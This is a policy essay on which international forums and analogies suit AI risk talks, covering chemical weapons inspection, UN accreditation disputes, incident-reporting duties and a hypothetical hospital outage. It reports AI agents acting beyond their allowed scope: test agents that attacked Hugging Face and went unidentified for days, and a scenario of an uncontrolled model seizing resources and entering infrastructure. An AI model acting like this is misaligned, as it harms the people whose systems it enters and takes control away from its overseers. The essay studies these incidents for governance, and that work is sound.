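Chips also improve, so a cap of 10,000 chips would allow much more computing after a few new generations, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as they are today. Inspectors would have to count computing power instead and keep revising the total. Another objection, a political one, is that a small club of countries controlling the supply would divide the world into those with advanced AI and those without. Many governments already make this complaint about the nuclear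 regime.

The chips argument supports monitoring the largest training runs, which need many chips in one place or in closely connected places. It doesn't help with models that already exist, so researchers who want to keep the comparison should probably say whether they mean training runs or existing models.

### Treaties that count missiles

Cold War treaties also limited missiles, which were large, separate objects with no civilian customers. Satellites could photograph many of the silos and submarines that held them, and inspectors could take physical measurements when satellites were not enough. A company's AI model has many civilian customers, and outside observers can't see what the armed forces are using it for.

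Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it cheaper to convert civilian systems to military use, which makes the two harder to tell apart. According to Hatz, Hickey draws on a 1987 missile treaty to recommend that engineers make military and civilian AI systems easier to distinguish. This would try to create the distinction rather than assume it already exists. Developers might manage this for dedicated military hardware, but anyone who copied a model could presumably remove a software marker.

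Rough equality between the rivals also seems to have mattered. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the United States first tried to preserve its nuclear advantage, and the era of arms control began after it had lost most of that advantage and both countries' new weapons had made deterrence unstable. Kimmel sees a closer parallel to AI in China's current behaviour, because China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind. Depending on whether they look to the 1970s or to China today, negotiators may expect a deal over AI or expect China to wait until it has caught up.

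Fujimoto and Benz concede that no comparison captures AI fully. Drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they list three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies lead in AI; nuclear weapons need physical materials and large facilities; and AI changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate. They still defend the comparison because the dangers are similarly large, rival superpowers have a long record of agreeing on nuclear verification, and AI researchers already know ideas such as deterrence.

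The record of agreement is the best of these reasons, although much of it depended on measurements that aren't yet possible for AI. A familiar comparison can help explain an issue, but Khong's work suggests that familiarity is a poor reason to trust it. The paper also says that adding chemical weapons and other comparisons would have fragmented its argument. That is a fair reason in a short paper, but governments have room to consider more comparisons.

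### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspection body. In some ways biology resembles AI more than nuclear technology does. A small laboratory can do dangerous work with ordinary equipment, and a tiny sample of a germ can multiply, so limits on quantity achieve little.

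Governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because many doubted that biological weapons were much use in war. The United States had given up its own in 1969, before the treaty existed. Even though many generals didn't want these weapons, the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly ran a huge programme. Armed forces don't have the same doubts about AI, which they already use and want more of.

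Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose secrets, including commercial ones. Negotiators of an AI treaty are likely to face both objections.

One feature of the Biological Weapons Convention is worth copying. It bans things by purpose, so it covers germs that were unknown in 1972. A promise not to develop AI for making biological weapons would likewise apply to models that don't exist yet. But inspectors can't tell a model's purpose by examining it, so the promise would be a norm rather than a limit they could check.

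### Inspecting an industry that makes useful things

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the nearest precedent for a civilian capability that can be turned into a weapon. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Thiodiglycol is used in ink and can also be made into mustard gas. *The Australia Group at 40*, published by Pearls and Irritations, says negotiations over the convention stalled in the 1980s partly over how to separate chemicals that matter for weapons from those in legitimate industrial use.

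The Chemical Weapons Convention places a general ban on chemicals intended for weapons and supports it with controls that vary with the danger. Three lists, called schedules, name particular chemicals, and a further category covers large plants that make other organic chemicals. The controls below come from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), which describes how Britain applies the treaty, and from *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper by the chemical industry's international association, ICCA.

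| Category | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: very few peaceful uses | Nerve agents, mustard gas | At most one tonne per country; licences for permitted uses |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol | Declarations of production, processing, consumption and trade; no trade with countries outside the treaty |
| Schedule 3: wide commercial uses | Phosgene | Declarations of production and trade; export controls |
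| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Inspectors may visit sites that make over 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

The lower figure in the last row makes sense because nerve agents contain phosphorus, and often fluorine, while mustard gas contains sulphur. A plant that handles these elements would be easier to convert to weapons production. Countries have also converted 23 former chemical weapons plants to peaceful purposes and destroyed another 74, according to UNIDIR (2026).

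The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member government to declare its relevant chemicals and facilities every year. *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), from the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, restates this duty. Governments report each year's activities within 90 days of the year's end, and forecast the next year's activities involving listed chemicals before that year starts. Inspectors then visit a selection of sites and compare what they find with the declarations.

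Britain's national authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year. Inspectors made five visits in 2025, two to a government defence laboratory and three to producers of unlisted organic chemicals. They took samples at one of the producers. Sixty-six organisations had declared that they produced these chemicals, so most of them were not inspected that year.

ICCA regards these routine visits as a confidence-building measure, and the British government describes them in much the same way. They are not designed to catch a determined cheat. A government that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection under a separate procedure, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons after that. The convention is therefore good evidence that inspectors can work inside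 a civilian industry, but much weaker evidence that they will find a state's secret weapons.

### How the chemical industry came to accept inspection

Chemical companies began participating actively in the negotiations in 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development* by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. ICCA later wrote that the industry had given the convention "full and unconditional support" throughout. But the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, published in September 1989, reported that producers had been divided over intrusive inspections and that the confidentiality of industrial secrets was a key issue in the talks.

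Representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers announced their support for a ban that month in Canberra, where Australia had brought the industry together with some 70 governments. American, European, Japanese and Australian companies had first negotiated privately for months. The last obstacle was developing countries' fear that a ban would hold back their economies. The companies also had to consider their reputation, since people had linked the spread of chemical weapons in the 1980s to sales by private firms.

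IDSA (2012) judges that support from the industry and civil society was critical to many countries' ratification of the treaty. In return, the industry got a say in how inspectors would treat its secrets by contributing to an annex on confidentiality. By the second review conference in 2008, ICCA reported no major problems with the annex.

The bargain over chemical weapons was easier than one over AI would be. Very little of the chemical industry's income came from nerve agents, so a ban meant some paperwork and occasional inspections for the companies. An AI company might have to accept limits on its most valuable product. Its products would also be harder to protect during an inspection, because anyone who copied the model would have the product itself.

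### Where chemicals and software differ

Suppose governments wrote a similar treaty for AI models. A company declares a dangerous model, and inspectors confirm that it is running only at the declared site. An employee then publishes a copy, and thousands of people have downloaded it by the next morning. If the inspectors returned, they could still find everything at the site as declared.

Quantity thresholds have the same problem. ICCA notes that a small laboratory could in theory make a chemical agent, but that military production also needs filling machines and storage tanks. An army needs a lot of nerve gas, which gives inspectors something to look for. An attacker with the computers to run a model may need only one copy, which has no physical bulk.

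Lists of controlled AI models would also be hard to maintain. Sarin has the same molecular structure wherever anyone makes it, but a developer can change what a model does with a little further training, and someone who downloads a harmless-looking model may be able to remove its safeguards. Governments would have to list capabilities instead of products and test each new version of a model for those capabilities.

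The Chemical Weapons Convention did not keep up with the chemical industry, and AI developers can change as much in a couple of years as that industry did between the 1980s and 2008. In 2008 the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) complained that negotiators had designed the convention for the industry of the 1980s. Its definition of a "plant site" no longer suited industrial parks, where one manager provides services to several companies but may have no right to let inspectors into their buildings. Modern plants kept their records in software, sometimes with no paper copy, and inspectors needed considerable expertise to read them. More than half the member countries still had not passed the laws that the convention requires.

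Some of the chemical weapons regime would still transfer to large AI developers and data centres, because governments can locate them. Governments could ask them for annual declarations, apply stricter controls to the riskiest work, agree in advance how to protect trade secrets, and keep routine visits separate from investigations of suspected cheating. None of these measures would work on copies of a model that are already held elsewhere.

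### AI as a cyber matter

Calling AI a cyber matter is a comparison, though it sounds like a plain description because AI models are software. It implies that the problem is someone breaking into a computer system, and that the remedy is for governments to promise restraint, companies to repair the flaw, and officials to warn each other.

Repairs work for ordinary software because the maker can send every customer a corrected version. If a published AI model turns out to produce instructions for making a pathogen, its developer can release a safer one, but people can keep using the old copies. The developer also doesn't always know what to repair, because it can't find a dangerous ability in a model the way an engineer finds a faulty line of code.

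Cyber norms are a poor model for accidents with AI agents because they depend on judging what a state did, knew or intended. They are hard to enforce even against deliberate theft. Kimmel calls the 2015 pledge by Obama and Xi short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent".

The comparison with cyber norms fits AI in several ways. Cyber tools and AI models are both easy to copy. In both fields, private companies own most of the systems, and victims struggle to identify an attacker. People who start from cyber norms are also less likely to promise a verification system that nobody can build. The comparison misleads them when they treat every danger from AI as an attack on a network.

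| Comparison | What the remedy relied on | Does AI have it? | What remains useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | A young technology in a few state projects; a shared shock | No | A warning against locking in one country's lead |
| Nuclear safeguards | Scarce material that inspectors can weigh | Chips partly; models no | Accounting for chips used in large training runs |
| Missile treaties | Separate military objects; rough equality between rivals | Mostly no | Verification of some military hardware |
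| Biological Weapons Convention | Doubts about the weapon's military value | No | Bans defined by purpose |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Known substances, large quantities, fixed plants, a cooperative industry | Data centres partly; copied models no | Declarations, graded controls, protection of trade secrets |
| Cyber norms | State conduct that others can judge; flaws that companies can repair | For some intrusions | Warnings and help between governments |

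### From the comparison to the delegation

A company might test an unreleased model and find that it could help a novice make a pathogen. Officials who think of AI as the new nuclear weapon will probably take the finding to arms control diplomats, who will look for something to limit and a way to inspect it. Officials who think of AI as a cyber matter will send experts in network defence and norms for states. Officials who compare AI to biological weapons might seek a promise about what it will be used for and ask health experts to help write it. Each delegation could do competent work without asking the company how it found the problem or who will have access to the model.

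The comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that government officials who work with industry should handle talks on AI security. Britain's authority for the convention is part of its energy department rather than its defence ministry, and deals mostly with companies and universities. Such officials would be more likely to ask about access. They might also spend years on lists and thresholds, as the chemical negotiators did.

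Fujimoto and Benz write that a reader could replace nuclear weapons with AI in their short history of the Cold War and see a similarly tumultuous story. That reader starts out thinking of two superpowers, an arms race and a treaty. But companies hardly appear in that history, and Fujimoto and Benz name them as a major difference between the two technologies.

R Street Institute makes a more modest nuclear comparison, likening the US-China talks to the Cold War hotline, which it values for crisis communication and not as a source of treaties. It therefore recommends a more modest goal, talks that avoid enforceable limits. But Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. The hotline didn't produce the treaty, but the timing gives no reason to think that crisis communication and enforceable limits exclude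 each other. R Street's better arguments against limits, such as the difficulty of detecting violations, don't depend on the hotline comparison.

Kimmel warns that China may see proposals modelled on arms control as a hidden attempt to contain it, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. An American delegation could therefore lose Chinese cooperation on a pathogen risk that worries both countries just by presenting that cooperation as the first step towards a treaty.

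Rand's commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists questions to answer before bringing AI into nuclear talks: which forums could be productive, which topics to discuss, and who should take part. It would make sense to settle the topic first. If the topic is a stolen AI model, for example, officials can see that counting warheads is not a useful precedent and that advice from the company's security staff would help.

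An introduction to the draft chemical weapons treaty from the Conference on Disarmament (1992), the Geneva body that negotiated it, said the treaty had "no precedent". The negotiators learned partly from trials. In 1991 the Conference received a report on two joint practice challenge inspections and another on a trial inspection in New Zealand. In 1992 Australia submitted the results of a trial at the kind of facility that handles widely used chemicals, along with a survey of its chemical industry.

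## Must companies and outside experts be in the room?

Governments needed the chemical industry's help to write the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they could negotiate over missiles almost alone. A government owns its missiles, tests them itself and is normally the first to know if one goes off course. Private companies build AI systems, run the tests and keep the records, so officials may have to discuss events they know about only from a company's account.

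### Who knew what in two incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted three days, but it took longer to find out who was responsible. These dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Fortune's coverage of the investigations:

- 11–13 July: OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.
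- 26 August: OpenAI published its report, along with reports by METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks.

So Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI could not have told the US government that the agents were its own until nine days after the attack began. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have called Washington on 16 July, but American officials could have said very little until OpenAI had checked its systems. A hotline between the two governments would not have made that check any faster.

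The outside groups mattered later, when METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Officials reviewing an incident would need that kind of detail, and they could get it only from the company's records or from someone the company had allowed to study those records.

The victim in the Australian case, which the prime minister disclosed on 23 September, was a government. Australian officials could examine their own servers to check OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. But they would need OpenAI to tell them what task the agent was carrying out and whether the agent had entered anyone else's systems.

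### The dispute over accreditation at the UN

Companies, universities and campaign groups need accreditation to attend the Global Mechanism's plenary meetings, and any state can keep an applicant out by objecting. In 2026 states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied. Russia objected to 43 of the 50, according to *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026). Hakmeh and Kaspar are not neutral, because their own organisations were among those blocked. A speaker for youth groups at the July session said more than 60 were blocked.

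States had until 20 May to object and did not have to explain why. The Chair, Egriselda López, then spoke to the eight countries that had objected and invited them to meet the organisations concerned. In July she told the plenary that all eight had reaffirmed their concerns, according to the United Nations transcript. The blocked organisations have no formal appeal, though they can apply again in a later year.

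States also rejected applicants to the working group that preceded the Global Mechanism, but at a lower rate. That group accredited 54 of 86 applicants, according to Digital Watch's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. This is a rejection rate of 37%, compared with 54% in 2026, although the two counts may not include exactly the same kinds of organisation. SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group* cites a researcher whose organisation was rejected, who said that most of the earlier vetoes came from Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine mainly opposed organisations based in Russia or aligned with it.

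Russia says that outside organisations should meet criteria including objectivity, and that it blocked some applicants because they had made politicised assessments. Kommersant reports that European countries also rejected some Russian applicants. The speaker for youth groups praised the EU and its members for being open about their position on participation.

Russia also wants the Mechanism to discuss what it calls the "militarisation of the private sector". Its delegate argued in July that the largest technology companies present themselves as neutral while working as contractors for armed forces and intelligence services. China similarly accused a country it didn't name, evidently the United States, of involving large technology companies directly in military cyber operations.

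This concern is reasonable for AI companies. Some of them work for the Pentagon, so a foreign government has good reason to doubt that their advice is neutral. But Russia raised the issue as a threat for governments to discuss and did not give it as the reason for particular objections. The concern also can't explain the whole list, which includes universities and digital rights groups, and blocking a company from a meeting doesn't weaken its ties to an army.

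Hakmeh and Kaspar argue for letting outsiders in mainly because many of the blocked organisations defend networks every day and may detect an attack before any government does. The exclusions also hurt poorer countries more, because rich governments can consult their own companies. Hakmeh and Kaspar add that experts who see a text only after governments have negotiated it will struggle to change it.

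Their point about influence on the text is stronger than the one about detecting attacks, because defenders can work together without taking part in UN talks. FIRST, an association of 874 incident response and security teams in 118 countries, told the July session that such teams routinely share information during attacks through trusted and often informal channels. States had accredited FIRST, but it still supported a protest against the exclusions. Microsoft also signed the protest.

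Even accredited organisations have little time to speak. Fourteen asked to speak at the session for outsiders on 22 July, and López gave each four minutes, less than an hour in total, according to the United Nations transcript. One was the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, which trains Russian diplomats. It argued for legally binding rules, as Russia does.

The thematic groups that meet in December 2026 may be more useful to outsiders. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) points out that objections apply only to formal meetings, and the thematic groups are informal. An AI company that a state had blocked from the plenary could therefore still explain a new risk to diplomats in December. Hakmeh and Kaspar consider the groups valuable for giving technical advice, but no substitute for a seat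 where governments negotiate the text.

### Guests of the Security Council and other forums

Russia has also opposed outsiders in arms control talks. On 16 November 2026 it objected to letting observers, including the EU and civil society groups, join the debate at the review conference on conventional weapons. This stopped the conference from adopting its agenda that day, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Løvold (2026) had noted the day before, in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*, that observers had long been allowed to speak at the conference. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine.

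States that have joined the UN's cybercrime treaty have a similar dispute. In January 2026 negotiators failed to agree on rules for outsiders at the treaty's future conferences, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

Yet in July a Russian deputy foreign minister praised the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance for bringing together "diplomats, scientists, and developers", according to TASS's *Russia welcomes launch of Global Dialogue on AI governance*. Russia may accept outsiders more readily there because the Global Dialogue doesn't negotiate rules. If so, AI companies will find it easiest to take part in the forums that have the least power.

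The Security Council is an exception, because it has real power but no single country can keep a guest out. It may invite anyone it considers competent to give it information. If a member objects, the Council can hold a procedural vote, which needs nine of the fifteen members to admit the speaker and can't be vetoed. AP reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council on the dangers of AI on 23 September.

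A briefing gives company heads a large audience, but it is a poor way to get information from them, because they choose what to say and ministers come to read their own statements. Godek and Elmgren's proposed US-China dialogue would instead put people from industry in subgroups controlled by officials. An engineer who came to several meetings could answer follow-up questions or correct misunderstandings. But the company might like having its engineer questioned by a rival government much less than addressing the Security Council.

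### What Track Two talks can do

Unofficial talks avoid most disputes over who may attend because the organisers choose the participants. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, counted 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel.

The best example for supporters of unofficial talks is Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

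Shanahan is describing the value of his own work, and others credit official diplomacy, including the Geneva talks of May 2024. Both accounts can be partly right. Experts may have worked out what human control could mean before officials had to negotiate a sentence about it. But nobody can show that the two leaders would have failed to agree without the unofficial talks.

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several of these talks in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, says people can speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. This helps with AI because an expert can admit, without embarrassing a government, that a safety test doesn't work. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a dialogue on economics and AI, finds that the talks help each side learn how the other makes decisions and what it won't accept.

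Kennedy also told KPBS that unofficial talks need some support from both governments, and can do preparatory work and gain time but can't replace leadership. Some participants said the Trump administration took less interest in the talks than earlier administrations had. Experts can't promise that a government will answer an alert, and they usually can't make a company hand over its records. So experts in Track Two talks could help draft a definition of an AI incident, but they could not have told anyone on 16 July whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

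### The case against a formal seat

Companies have a commercial interest in the outcome of AI talks. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compares the prices of two leading models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, charged $3.96 for a million tokens of output (tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces), while Anthropic charged $20. If an American company recommended strict limits on open models such as those from China, the advice might be sound, but the limits could also remove a competitor that charges a fifth of the price. Officials would find it hard to tell whether the company was motivated by security or profit.

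Companies may also skew the agenda without meaning to. They know most about the risks they test for, so talks that rely on them could neglect risks that nobody tests for, or harm to people who aren't their customers. Other governments may distrust a proposal because of who made it. In September, American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and the idea was poorly received in China, KPBS reported. A country that is behind in AI has reason to be suspicious when those ahead propose that everyone slow down.

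One reason to keep companies out of the talks is that their engineers could reveal trade secrets under questioning from Chinese officials. But an American diplomat who doesn't understand the technology could also reveal them without noticing. Singer therefore wants the US government to work closely with developers before it shares anything, while bearing in mind that developers have their own interests.

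If several AI companies in a subgroup agreed to delay their next models, they could also face lawsuits under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Encouragement from officials would not necessarily protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise petrol prices by showing that government employees had known and approved of it. The same risk could apply to the American suggestion, made before the September talks, that AI companies should "police themselves".

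Sharing warnings is legally much safer than agreeing on delays. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that companies could properly exchange information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. A subgroup that discussed only incidents would probably have few legal problems, but its members would have to avoid discussing prices and release dates.

Even if American and Chinese companies had equal seats, the Chinese experts would also be less independent of their government than the American ones. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so American participants would have to assume that anything they told a Chinese company could reach the Chinese government. A Chinese company is less likely to contradict its government in front of foreigners. Anthropic had a public dispute with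 the White House in 2026, and a Chinese developer would probably not risk a similar dispute with its own government. However, China already regards large American technology companies as contractors for the US armed forces.

These objections are strongest against a seat with a say in decisions. They are weaker against asking companies for facts.

### Four ways to involve companies

Governments can get much of what companies know without giving them a formal seat.

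| Method | What companies provide | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation beforehand | Written advice on topics and early signs of danger | Governments | Too slow for an incident |
| Technical advisers in a delegation | Answers during the talks; advice on what is safe to share | The head of the delegation | Advisers may favour their employer |
| Parallel industry track | Common technical rules | Companies, within the law | Cannot commit governments |
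| Domestic duty to report incidents | Facts about a particular incident | The government that receives the report | The company may not know what happened |

Consultation is the easiest to arrange. After the May summit, Washington asked for public comments on the new US-China Board of Trade, including on tariff changes. Kimmel wants it to do the same for AI safety. His proposed questions include which safety efforts would work less well without the other government, and what early signs of danger the latest open models give. Anyone can reply, so officials would also hear from universities and smaller companies that a delegation would have no room for. Large companies may still send the longest and best-prepared answers.

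An adviser in a delegation can help during the talks, for instance by explaining that two tests with similar names measure different things. Bringing experts in this way also gets around vetoes at the UN, since each government chooses its own delegation. Hakmeh and Kaspar urge sympathetic governments to include independent experts from organisations that other governments have blocked. A government could reduce the risk of commercial bias by choosing advisers from several companies, or from a public body that tests models. It would still have to keep an adviser from learning a competitor's secrets.

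A parallel track would let companies work on problems that governments don't need to settle. At a conference in Wuzhen, China, in November 2026, Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an initiative on trust in AI agents at the UN's telecommunications agency, told Global Times that American and Chinese companies could work with European ones on shared protocols and safeguards for agents. For example, if agents from different companies had to identify themselves in the same way, a victim might find out sooner whose agent was in its network, which would have been useful in July.

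Politics can interrupt a parallel track too. Just before the conference, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. American companies could still work with DeepSeek, and Microsoft had already offered one of its models to customers. But companies that wanted to sell to those agencies might hesitate to adopt a standard that DeepSeek had helped write.

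Requiring companies to report incidents to their own government best fits the new channel between Washington and Beijing. That government then decides whether to warn the other. No company has to speak to a foreign state, and the government that receives the warning knows it is official.

A national duty meant to supply a hotline with reports would need a shorter deadline and a broader definition of an incident than the law California passed in 2025, as well as an office that can contact the channel's staff at night. The California law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a 15-day limit had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, starting when OpenAI found out about its agents on 20 July, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August. The law might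 not have covered the attack at all, because it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured.

It would also need to let companies file a first report before they know the cause. By 16 July, Hugging Face could have reported an attack by unknown agents, and its government could then have asked all large developers to check their systems. A duty that applied only to the company responsible would have produced no report until 20 July.

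Companies may hesitate to report quickly if they don't know where the information will go. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report newly discovered security flaws to its industry ministry within two days, and foreign researchers have worried that Chinese intelligence services could use the flaws before anyone fixes them. An American company might have similar worries about an incident report that Washington passes to Beijing. The two governments could agree in advance that an alert will say which networks are affected and how to block the agent, but not how the agent got in.

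## Which subject fits which forum: a comparison and a worked example

The topics that did best in Kimmel's poll of thirteen people would belong in at least three different forums. Nuclear risk would normally go to military or arms control talks, and using new models to close flaws in open-source software would suit cyber talks. The former US officials gave only these two topics better than even odds.

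When Kimmel combined everyone's ratings for feasibility and value, nuclear risk stayed in the top four but the software topic dropped out. The other three topics in the top four were chemical, biological and nuclear threats; biosecurity; and non-state actors. These depend largely on who can use a civilian model and for what, so they fit best in a separate dialogue.

A poll of seven officials is too small to settle the matter. On its scale of 1 to 5, one official changing a rating from 2 to 4 would move the average by almost 0.3 points. All seven were American, and Chinese negotiators might find quite different topics feasible. Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which drew on documents collected in April 2024. That was two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so the list may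 give runaway agents less space than they would get now.

### Mandates, experts and members

The poll covered topics but not where to discuss them. A forum suits a subject if it has a mandate to discuss that subject, people who understand it, and the governments that can act on it, but few forums have all three.

| Subject | Mandate | Experts | Members who matter | What moving it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
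| AI in nuclear command | Nuclear and military talks | Officers who run warning systems; engineers who know how models fail | Nuclear-armed states | Knowledge of how warnings reach a leader |
| AI-found software flaws | Cyber talks | Incident response teams, companies, software maintainers | Every state, because they use the same software | Contact with people who can repair the flaw |
| Biological misuse | Biological Weapons Convention for weapons; US-China dialogue for access to models | Biologists and model testers | The United States and China first, then everyone | The link between a test result and a decision to release |
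| Loss of control of an agent | US-China incident channel; cyber talks if the agent enters a network | Developers and government testing centres | The country where the agent runs and those it reaches | A way to report an accident without seeming to admit an attack |
| Theft of a model | Split between cyber, cybercrime and economic talks | Company security staff, police, trade lawyers | Wherever the thief and the copies are | Police help or trade pressure, depending on the move |

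The argument for leaving nuclear command with the armed forces is mostly about secrecy. Trade officials don't know how a radar warning reaches a president, and their governments would hesitate to tell them. The UN has a different problem, because the United States said there in October 2026 that the UN was not the right setting to debate "superintelligence" in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Supporters of international rules plan to meet at a summit on military AI in Nairobi in April 2027, but the United States and China didn't sign the last summit's document.

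The remaining option is talks between the armed forces. *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, from UA.News, reports that a US-China defence working group on crisis communication met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and that the two governments are preparing a memorandum on the subject. Officers there could presumably discuss AI failures along with other causes of a crisis. But an older military dispute could still hold up progress on AI, a risk Rand described.

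Software flaws look easier to assign to a forum, because one of the UN's eleven cyber norms already covers reporting them. China, the Netherlands, Czechia and Singapore were among the states that also wanted such reporting on the UN's list of confidence-building measures. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a UNIDIR study of the negotiations, reports that the working group left it off the list and wrote guidance on the norm instead. China's support is encouraging for anyone who also wants flaw reporting on a US-China agenda.

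A government that learns of an unrepaired software flaw may prefer to keep it secret, because the flaw can be used to break into systems. The software's maintainer most needs to know about the flaw, but is often a volunteer with no seat in any forum. Cyber diplomats could agree that maintainers should be told first and leave the reporting to companies. In arms control talks, each side would probably see the same flaw as a weapon and so have more reason to hide it.

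Talks on biological misuse need biologists who can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous and engineers who know how the company got that answer. No existing forum reliably brings them together, and one that did would have to limit what they said. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that dialogues about advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive uses, or accidentally reveal a country's capabilities. Officials could safely compare who tests a model, at what stage, and who can stop its release. The risk of disclosure is a good reason to start with two countries. But many laboratories that could make a pathogen are elsewhere, so the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention would eventually have to hear about the talks.

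Loss of control is the hardest subject to place, even within one government. On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The agencies were the standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. If the United States needs all three to write its own guidance, it will probably need all three to answer a Chinese alert.

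Membership is also a problem here. Ruhl imagined a case in which China learns that an AI laboratory in a third country has lost control of a model, which is gathering resources on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. China might call Washington, but only the third country's government could order the laboratory to stop. That government has a seat in the Global Mechanism, but the plenary meets only once a year.

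The right forum for a case of model theft depends on who took the model. If criminals took it, the UN cybercrime convention could help police obtain electronic evidence from other countries. But governments still disagree about how to apply the convention, and Anjum and Abdalla report that China and Russia already want to add offences. China's proposals cover intellectual property and false information spread with AI, and Russia's cover the criminal use of AI. If a company asked for help in tracing a copy, its case could become part of a dispute about free speech. If a foreign army took the model, neither the convention nor the 2015 pledge on commercial theft would help much.

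Theft also fits a warning channel badly, because a government that tells a rival about a stolen model reveals that there is a copy to find. It might do so if the thief were a terrorist group that frightened both countries. Otherwise it would probably call its own police and not tell the rival.

### A hospital network goes down

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing disrupts a group of Chinese hospitals at 9 a.m. on a Saturday in January, Beijing time, which is 8 p.m. on Friday in Washington. At first, nobody knows whether a state ordered the disruption.

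- **Hour 0:** The agent shuts down the system that carries laboratory results. Doctors postpone operations. Staff suspect a fault or ransomware, the kind of attack that crippled Ireland's health service in 2021.
- **Hour 2:** The hospitals disconnect the system and call China's national incident response team, which traces the traffic to rented servers in the United States.
- **Hour 3:** Chinese officials try three routes at once: the UN cyber contact directory, the defence telephone link and the new AI channel.
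- **Hour 12:** The company discovers that the agent is its own, stops it and tells the US government.
- **Hour 51:** The earliest time for a call on the defence link.

Only the last entry follows from a reported rule, the 48 hours' notice that Karson and Koh describe. The rest are assumptions, and the one at hour 12 is generous.

More than 120 countries had joined the UN directory when UNIDIR published *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, and the example assumes that China and the United States were among them. Rules that the United Nations published in 2023 allow the Chinese technician to call or email an American technician, describe the incident, ask for information and suggest a way to keep talking. Under the same rules, telling a state that its territory is being used for a wrongful act doesn't imply that the state is responsible, so China can ask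 for help without accusing anyone.

The first delay may come immediately, because each state decides whether and how to respond. Twice a year the UN tests whether contacts are reachable and gives them 48 hours to confirm receipt. The first test, in 2024, asked for a reply within 24 hours. A real emergency may bring a faster answer, but officials are not obliged to give one.

If the American technician does answer, they still have to find the company. The directory lists only government contacts, and Dominioni notes that both China and the United States were cautious when states discussed adding contacts in private companies. The technician would have to ask the firm that rents out the servers who its customer was. Read strictly, the directory's confidentiality rule would require China's consent before the technician passed on any details. An official would probably get that consent quickly,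 or not think to ask for it, but the rule is awkward for incidents that only a company can stop.

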